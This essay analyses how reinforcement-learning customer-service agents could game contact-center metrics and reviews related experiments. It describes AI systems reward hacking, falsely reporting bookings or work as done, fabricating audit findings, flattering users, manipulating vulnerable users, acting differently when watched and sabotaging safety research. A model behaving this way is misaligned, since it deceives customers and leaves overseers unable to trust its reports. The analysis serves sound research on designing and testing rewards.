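| Practice | Would training find it? | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging up on a caller | Yes, if the price of time is high enough | A penalty for unsolved cases that exceeds the value of the time saved |
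| Transferring a caller it could have helped | Yes, if a transfer ends the episode cheaply | Counting the next agent's time and result in the same reward |
| Marking an unsolved case as solved | Yes, if it enters the code itself | A resolution record that it can't change |
| Telling a caller to wait past the repeat-contact window | Yes, if a missing repeat call counts as success | Checking whether the promised work was done |
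| Pleading for a top rating | Yes, if it already knows how people plead | No survey reward for calls in which it raises the rating |
| Choosing who gets the survey | No | Letting it offer the survey, or pass on angry callers first |
| Hanging up to rest | No, though a price per minute can look like tiredness | Charging for call time while idle time is free |
| Taking revenge on rude callers | No | Rude callers who take longer or are harder to help |
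| Sabotaging co-workers | No | A bonus for outranking agents who share its queue |

False closure is probably the easiest of these to learn because it takes one action, doesn't depend on the customer's reaction and is rewarded immediately. Whether it remains worthwhile depends on the penalty. During Beam's training on programming tasks, a second model checked for cheating in solutions that had passed their tests. A flagged solution lost its reward for correctness but kept its length penalty, so it earned the same as an honest failure of equal length. In a contact center, this rule would discourage false closure on easy cases. But on a case the learning agent can't solve, a false closure would earn no less than an honest failure even if it were caught. Suppose a successful closure earns 1 point. If the check catches 90% of false closures, the other 10% still earn the reward, so the designers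 need an extra penalty of more than 0.11 points per detected case to make honest failure the better choice. If the check catches only half, the extra penalty has to exceed 1 point.

A learning agent has less reason than a human one to transfer customers, since it can serve many at once and a transfer saves only the cost of the minutes avoided. Stoianov and colleagues' reward discourages transfers more precisely. A transfer earns nothing unless it meets certain conditions, such as the customer having asked for a human. Even then, it earns less if another response sampled for the same conversation gave a written answer and scored higher. This comparison comes close to testing whether the agent could have helped.

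Many companies, however, buy such systems to reduce the number of conversations that reach a human. Rewarding that reduction would teach the learning agent to keep customers it should transfer. Stoianov and colleagues aim to raise the share of conversations closed without a human, but they don't treat closure as proof of resolution, so they also track how many customers return within 48 hours.

Training can reward delay even when the label arrives late. Outlearn reports that the software company Zendesk counts a case as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity, provided an AI check has found the answer relevant. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* presents such checks as the industry's highest standard. But "give it ten days" may well be relevant and would keep many customers quiet for 72 hours.

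In the earlier example of a seven-day window, agents solved 70% of cases and got credit for 80%. Suppose a learning agent gets the same results when it tries to solve each problem, and that if it instead tells every customer to wait, 80% of them don't call back within the week. Both approaches then get credit for 80% of cases, so with any penalty on handle time, however small, the agent scores higher by spending three minutes telling a customer to wait than by spending eight minutes trying to solve the problem.

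In Rad and colleagues' model, faulty labels only slow learning as long as solved cases are more likely than unsolved ones to get the good label. If unsolved cases are more likely to get it, training makes the system worse. But their basic model gives every wrong answer the same chance of getting the good label. A learning agent that can choose between ways of failing will move toward the one that gets it most often. In the example, the agent learns to tell people to wait, even though solved cases always get the good label and unsolved ones get it only 80% of the time.

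A learning agent could pick up a plea such as "I could lose my job over this" even though it has no job. If customers who read the sentence give more top ratings, the reward rises and training makes the sentence more common. Customers who know they are talking to software may not be moved, but the agent could also tell them that their rating affects how it behaves in future, which would be true if the company trained it on ratings. A plea needn't mention the survey. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model, rewarded for users' "love" reactions, that began to overuse the phrase "bye, sending love!"

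A learning agent could also act as if it wanted rest. If each minute of conversation carries a penalty of b and idle minutes carry none, the agent gains by ending a call even when nobody else is waiting, as a tired human agent would. Its records might look much like those of the bank agents who hung up for a break. Penalizing idle minutes at the same rate would remove most of this behavior, because hanging up would only replace one penalty with another. The call-routing system already loses 1 point for each second that staff are idle.

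The reward can lead a learning agent to hang up on rude callers without any motive of revenge. Suppose rude callers take 12 minutes to help and the chance of success is 50%. At b = 0.05, helping them earns −0.1 on average, so the agent would hang up on them and go on serving polite callers with ordinary problems. It would also hang up on a polite caller whose problem was just as slow and uncertain. It would have no reason to leave a rude caller on hold, because the minutes would count against it.

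A learning agent gains nothing from sabotaging a co-worker if its reward depends only on its own calls, though its needless transfers may hurt colleagues by accident. An agent rewarded for its rank would gain by spoiling any rivals' cases it could reach, and it would lack the scruples of the Chicago fundraisers. GRPO also makes each response compete with others in its group, but those responses come from separate copies of the conversation and can't interfere with one another.

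### Finding a practice or copying it

A learning agent can discover some practices with no knowledge of people. If it starts by pressing four buttons at random (continue, hold, transfer and disconnect), it will soon try hanging up. But a system that picked each word at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 would produce "Give it ten days" only about once in 10 quadrillion attempts. Language models produce such phrases easily because they were trained on a great deal of human writing, which includes advice to be patient and pleas for good ratings. A reward can make a model use these pleas more often, but they originally came from people.

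A model can also learn a practice by copying it, without being rewarded for it. If designers trained a model to imitate the Israeli bank's calls from before October 1999, about 7% of its calls would end within 10 seconds, even though it would never need a rest. If all of those short calls were hang-ups, reward training with b = 0.1, as above, would then raise hang-ups from 7% to half of calls in about 200 updates, compared with 1,200 from a start of 1%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of head start "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

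Designers give models the same head start on purpose. Reflection wanted Beam to decline questions when it didn't know the answer, but the model rarely did. The company therefore first trained it on examples in which two thirds of the responses declined to answer, and only then began rewarding the behavior. Training a learning agent on transcripts full of early closures would be just as effective at preparing it to game its targets.

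A learning agent can pick up behavior that resembles gaming even from honest transcripts. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in human agents' replies and could fully verify only about three quarters of them from the records available to their learning agent. About half of the rest concerned missing or incomplete customer records. A human agent who writes that a bonus will arrive on Friday may have seen the date on his screen. A learning agent that copies the sentence without access to that information makes a promise it has no basis for, and the customer may still give it a top rating. The researchers' remedy was to reward the learning agent for covering only those claims it could have checked.

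A copied habit can also spread because it happens to accompany something that pays. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in a trait's average = covariance of w and s

where s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and w is the factor by which an update changes that response's probability. Suppose 20% of a learning agent's replies are curt, and curt replies tend to be quick. If an update multiplies the probability of curt replies by 1.08 and of the others by 0.98, the share of curt replies rises to 21.6%, although the reward contains nothing about tone. A cutting remark picked up from an angry agent's transcripts could spread in the same way, and customers might take it for spite.

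A center can test whether a model discovered a practice or copied it by measuring how common the practice is before reward training, then training two copies of the model, one rewarded on the scorecard and the other on verified results. If the practice is equally common before training and under both rewards, it probably came from the data. If it grows only under the scorecard, it is spreading because the scorecard rewards it. The center could also remove every plea for a good rating from the transcripts, although a model trained on general text would still be able to produce such pleas.

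A third route, which depends less on any particular trick, is reasoning about the reward itself. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training favors such reasoning, provided that it helps on average and transfers well between tasks. An agent trained on many scorecards might then read a new center's rules and work out which metrics are easy to game, without having tried or seen the trick before. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures involved. Even without further training, a running record of results may be enough for an agent to learn to game a metric. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) sets up a service agent whose instructions define success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more and whose memory lists how often each action achieved it.

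### Could learned norms replace conscience?

In the model of cheating that Nagin and colleagues tested on fundraisers, guilt is an added deterrent that a bonus has to outweigh. Earlier training could give a learning agent a similar reluctance to mislead people. The simplest effect would be a lower starting rate of hang-ups. If the agent began by hanging up on one caller in 10,000, hang-ups would take about 111,000 updates to reach half of calls, compared with 1,200 if it began at one in 100. The reluctance would therefore keep hang-ups rare only if training ended early enough. A run that stopped after 10,000 updates would leave them at about one call in 9,000.

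Designers can make a norm last longer by charging the learning agent for drifting away from its starting behavior. In the two-action example, training then settles at

final odds = starting odds × e^(gap ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the charge. With hang-ups starting at 1% and a gap of 0.09, a β of 0.01 lets them rise to 99%, while a β of 0.1 holds them at 2.4%. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that a tenfold increase in this charge lowered the measured reward and produced better answers. As with guilt, though, a large enough gain overcomes it. If b rises to 0.2, the gap grows to 0.88, and hang-ups reach 99% even with the stronger charge. The charge also protects whatever habits the model started with, including any it copied from the transcripts.

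A norm is safer if the reward supports it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes practice environments in which an automated scorer checks only whether the learning agent completed its task. Such a scorer rewards the agent for finishing even when a person would have wanted it to stop. Training can also reward good conduct directly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report in *Beneficial Trait RL* that OpenAI found rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behavior on a range of other tests. Their own attempt to repeat this worked well on one open model and much less well on others.

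A learning agent may behave well in training for the wrong reason. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that identical behavior in training can lead to very different results later, depending on what motivated it. A penalty for detected hang-ups could teach the agent to stay on the line always, or only when someone seems to be checking. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, urges caution about predicting how training affects motives, as opposed to actions.

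A contact center could test for this by repeating the fundraising firm's experiment, in which the audits seemed to stop. It could run the learning agent through thousands of simulated calls, with and without signs of monitoring, and compare how often the agent closed cases early. The test matters more for a learning agent than for human agents, whose consciences differ. If a company uses one learning agent for all its calls, the same policy handles each of them, so if the norm fails, it can fail on every call of the same kind.

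## What experiments with trained language models show

Nobody seems to have trained a language model on a contact center's full scorecard and published how often it then hung up, transferred callers needlessly or closed cases early. In the closest experiments, researchers trained models on simulated service calls or on simulated users' ratings. In other experiments, the models did different work, but their rewards had some of the same weaknesses as a contact center's metrics.

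### Simulated airline customers

In tau-bench, a set of simulated service tasks, one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent, who can look up and change bookings. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained two models on the airline tasks. Each conversation earned an outcome reward of 1 if the airline's database ended in the correct state and 0 if it didn't. The reward didn't depend on speed, the customer's opinion or the model's own report of what it had done.

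In the best runs with this reward alone, the larger model's success rate on new tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.0%, and the smaller model's from 63.8% to 64.6%. Each model attempted 50 tasks four times. With 200 attempts, chance could easily move the difference between two such rates by five points, so the larger model's gain is probably real, but the smaller model's may not be. The larger model was also inconsistent. It succeeded in 68% of attempts but completed only 44% of tasks all four times.

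In one conversation, chosen to illustrate the improvement, a customer kept flattering the agent while asking to cancel two reservations and change a third. Before training, the model took 56 turns and 27 minutes and tried to cancel the wrong reservation. After training, it took 28 turns and less than ten minutes, and its changes were correct. Handle time fell by 65% although the reward did not measure speed. A human agent who had learned the booking system might get faster in much the same way.

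A reward based on the database removes the incentive for false closure, because saying that a flight is cancelled doesn't cancel it. But it may still reward hanging up on some customers. If a customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid, the correct final state could be an unchanged database, so a learning agent would earn the same reward for hanging up immediately as for explaining the rules. If 30% of tasks were like this, hanging up on everyone would earn 0.3 on average, far less than honest work. But hanging up only on customers with forbidden requests wouldn't lower the agent's reward, so the success rate wouldn't reveal it.

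*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a newer version of the tasks, covering telecom, retail and airlines, and again scores each conversation by its final state. It also caps conversations at 30 turns, which gives a learning agent a reason to finish within 30 turns but no reason to finish in five rather than 25.

Modecrua and colleagues also tried rewarding individual steps, with 0.3 for each lookup and 0.1 for changes to the records that the task didn't call for. A call center that paid agents for every screen they opened would be making a similar mistake. The larger model trained this way succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 68% with the outcome reward alone. The researchers attribute about 70% of the gap to a lower learning rate, so the drop is weak evidence that the model was padding its calls with pointless lookups. They attribute part of the rest to how the training software combined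 the two kinds of reward, which could discourage even necessary lookups in conversations that failed. After they stopped rewarding lookups, penalized the needless changes and combined the rewards differently, the larger model reached 69.5% and the smaller one 66.7%.

### A bonus for finishing sooner

The closest experiment to a handle-time target comes from computer security. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), researchers trained a model with four versions of a reward, two of which included a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. At their best, all four versions succeeded on 87% to 90% of new tasks. By the end of training, adding the bonus had lowered success by eight points, from 83% to 75% with a plain reward and from 87% to 79% with one that already took cost into account.

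Each of these rates comes from 100 test runs, so either drop could be due to chance, though chance is less likely to produce the same drop twice. The models with the bonus often tried familiar methods before looking at the evidence. A hurried human agent does much the same when he tells a caller to restart her router before she finishes describing the fault.

Success on the training tasks stayed high while success on new ones fell. A contact center that tested its learning agent only on the kinds of calls it had trained on might therefore see shorter calls and no loss of quality. Stopping the training earlier would have avoided most of the drop in this experiment. The experiment shows how a speed bonus can encourage haste, but it doesn't test whether a model would abandon a customer to save time, which it would do under the previous section's arithmetic if each minute were penalized heavily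 enough.

### Reporting work that nobody did

*Tmax* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to operate a computer through typed commands. The model had to extract figures from a set of financial documents, but it accidentally deleted the documents. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. In its reasoning, it wrote that the evaluation "likely checks the final state". This closely resembles what a call-center agent does when marking an unsolved case as solved because the manager reads only the codes.

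The model scored zero on the test, so the trick didn't work this time. The researchers found only two clear cases of reward hacking in what they call a light check, too few to establish that the training caused either one.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) provides better evidence that the reward was responsible. Rosu and Wang trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, then for its investigations of models in which they had planted a behavior. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. A learning agent scored by software that reads its conversations would have a similar incentive, since "I've fixed that for you" looks good in a transcript even if it's false.

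Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each alone, which made the reward harder to game. In half of the training, they used models with nothing to find, to discourage false alarms. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. A contact center could compare two attempts at the same simulated customer's problem, and include problems that the learning agent can't solve, so that it practices admitting when it can't solve one.

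### The booking that always fails

The experiment that most resembles a service call with a satisfaction survey is in Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A user asks a chatbot to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or tickets for an event. The chatbot tries, but the booking tool returns an error, which the user can't see. A second model, playing the user, then rates the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10. The researchers took the average rating weighted by probability:

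reward = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the simulated user would give an 8 with probability 70% and a 3 with probability 30%, the reward is 6.5.

In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the top sixteenth of conversations and fewer like those in the bottom sixteenth. Most runs sampled 160 conversations per environment, which would make ten good examples and ten bad ones. If the chatbot hid the error in only three of the 160 and all three got top ratings, a practice that appeared in 2% of conversations would supply 30% of the good examples. This may help explain why harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been through safety training and almost never behaved this way in the booking task.

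Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned three ways to avoid mentioning it. Sometimes it falsely told users that the booking had gone through, which is the same as a false closure. Sometimes it discouraged them from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, as a contact-center agent might discourage a caller from pursuing a request. Sometimes it carried on as if there had been no error and asked for more details, like the IT staff who set a case to "waiting for user" to stop the clock.

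The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They told GPT-4o-mini that users couldn't see the tool's responses and that hiding an error was deception. The filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. Critics of balanced scorecards predict that human agents will similarly switch to whichever practice the center checks least. Williams and colleagues give a clear example of such a switch, although it occurred in software and their filter caught lies better than hints.

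The setup also made gaming unusually attractive. The booking tool failed every time, so the chatbot could never earn a good rating by making the booking. The error message also included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which may have discouraged some honest replies. In a real center where 5% of bookings fail, a learning agent could handle most of its training calls honestly, but it could still learn to lie when a booking failed.

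The simulated users rated the chatbot within two turns, before they could find out that a booking had failed. This resembles a survey sent minutes after a call, but not a center that counts repeat contacts for a month. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with short ones, but training at that length was too unstable for the result to be conclusive. In the booking task, the same small model played both the user and the chatbot, so the chatbot may have learned what gets high ratings from a copy of itself. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior in the role of the chatbot, so the behavior is less likely to be specific to Llama.

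### Ratings from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check.

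A small change in weights can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 25% of the weight on ratings, the honest reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.675. With 35%, the flattering reply does, 0.705 to 0.66. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights.

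OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive numbers. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

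This is stronger evidence than a simulation in one respect, because real people gave the ratings and the company had a strong incentive to make a good product. But the update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a version trained without the ratings for comparison. The model seems more like a friendly agent who tells callers what they want to hear than one who begs for a 10, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it asked for good ratings.

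### Finding the customers who are easy to influence

A human agent may plead for good ratings only with callers who sound sympathetic. Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would also learn which users to target, using chatbots that discussed problems such as gambling and smoking. Some simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their habit, and the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their habit, while giving the others appropriate advice.

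In this experiment the profiles described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. The researchers therefore tested versions without that hint. In one, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

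The errors follow from the reward. If q is the probability that a customer is easy to influence, pleading raises the expected rating when

q × gain > (1 − q) × loss

Suppose a plea gains two rating points from an easily influenced customer and loses one from anyone else. Pleading then raises the expected rating when the probability that the customer is easily influenced is more than a third. If only 2% of customers are easily influenced, a learning agent needs a clue that is about 25 times as common among them as among the rest before it pleads.

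This kind of targeting would be hard for a supervisor to notice. A random sample of 20 calls has a 67% chance of including none from the vulnerable 2%. Williams and colleagues found that, with 2% of users vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. When they mixed safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, the harmful behavior barely declined but the test scores improved. A center would do better to search conversations with the customers most likely to be influenced, such as those who gave unexpectedly high ratings after an unsolved problem.

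### Whether training creates something like a motive

None of these models needed to have a good rating as its goal. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. His example of reward hacking without reward-seeking is a well-known game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points but had no concept of a reward. A model that decides not to cheat because a grader might notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

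*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motive" to mean a description of how a model responds to its inputs that helps predict its decisions. Calling reward-seeking a motive in this sense makes no claim about what happens inside the model, including whether it feels anything.

Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to find such a motive. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment nearly always explained harmful advice as good for the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and checked whether its behavior changed too.

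Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They repeated the experiment with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

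The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 points to 78. The late version already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it worse. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it break its promise much less often, which suggests that its good behavior depended on what it expected to be scored on.

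Højmark and colleagues also tested whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents more thoroughly. They gave models invented preferences about coding style that set the grader against users or developers in some cases, and two other authorities against each other in the rest. Across 14 tests, the tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training, while the effect of the other pairings changed little. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that rewarded cheating on tests.

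In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reward training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it used public models, and vigji released the code and data. Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model can recognize such an experiment as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and followed the user's preference.

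The difference may come from the variety of the training, since *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training favors reasoning about reward. In its toy model, each tenfold drop in the starting probability of such reasoning multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. Nobody has shown that this explains Olmo, but Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures, might help settle the question. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues developed the framework and tested it on several kinds of reward training.

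### Learned norms and learned spite

Earlier training can restrain a model, as conscience restrains some human agents, but how well it does so seems to depend on how the model learned its rules. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares a model trained on rules it was assigned with one trained on rules grounded in values. Both rarely cheated before the researchers rewarded them for cheating on programming tasks. Afterward, on separate tasks where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating, the model with assigned rules cheated 52% of the time and the model with value-based rules 13%.

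Ordinary programming training, with tasks that the researchers hadn't deliberately made easy to cheat on, had a different effect. The model with assigned rules cheated on only 0.5% of the same tasks, and the one with value-grounded rules on 6.4%. But the first model's rate of lying on an honesty test rose from 18.6% to 25.2%, and the second's from 18.2% to 22.7%. A contact center that rewarded only verified solutions might therefore still need to check whether its learning agent had become less truthful with customers.

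Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes an experiment in which the company trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. The model also began to sabotage safety research, which the cheating reward didn't require. Anthropic explains this by suggesting that a model trained to cheat infers what sort of person cheats and takes on that person's other traits. If so, a learning agent rewarded for false closures might also become hostile to customers or co-workers, even though the previous section's reasoning suggests it would have no reason to sabotage anyone unless sabotage was rewarded.

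*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews other researchers' mixed results and notes that when a team led by Sid Black repeated Anthropic's work with open models, they consistently got reward hacking but not the wider harm. It also lists three measures that worked for Anthropic: preventing the cheating, using varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting, so that it doesn't associate cheating with bad character. It would be odd to tell a customer service system that false closures are acceptable, but it might be safer than forbidding them while rewarding them.

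### Practices that still need an experiment

No experiment described here tests whether a model would hang up to avoid a per-minute penalty, or transfer a customer it could have helped because the transfer ends its part of the call. None tests whether a model would tell a customer to wait until a repeat-contact window had passed, control who gets a survey, plead openly for a top rating, or sabotage a co-worker's cases to win a bonus based on rank. The booking experiment comes close to false closure and to discouraging a customer, but its reward was a rating, not a record of resolution.

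A model may not try some of these practices often enough to learn them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that, in an artificial world of rule-based problems, models learned a new action only when enough groups of attempts contained a success with it. If a learning agent told one customer in 10,000 to wait, only about eight in 10,000 groups of eight would contain an example. The threshold for a contact center is unknown, and the researchers warn that their results don't predict what happens with models of other sizes.

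Forecasts based on a model's early behavior look promising. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Reflection's forecasts of how much each part of the reward would rise with the results of 318 training runs, and reports a correlation of 0.79. Reflection also correctly predicted, from measurements taken before training, whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink when the reward changed. The company tested these forecasts on its own models and training recipe, so a contact center would have to check whether they work for customer service.

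Companies that already use learning agents could provide better evidence than any of these experiments. They know how often customers contacted them again after the software recorded a resolution, and which conversations the software passed to a human who then solved the problem in a minute. But they seldom publish these figures, and a company whose learning agent misled customers would hardly want to, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare.

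Researchers could study much of this without them. They could train three copies of a model on the tau-bench tasks, one rewarded for leaving the database in the correct final state, one for the same result with a penalty for each minute, and one for its score on a scorecard that includes a resolution code the model enters itself. To detect a rise in hang-ups from 1% to 3%, they would need about 800 test conversations for each copy, a modest number with simulated customers. Delay would be harder to study. A simulated customer who hears "give it ten days" exists only until the conversation ends, so the researchers would also have to decide how many call back, and on which day.
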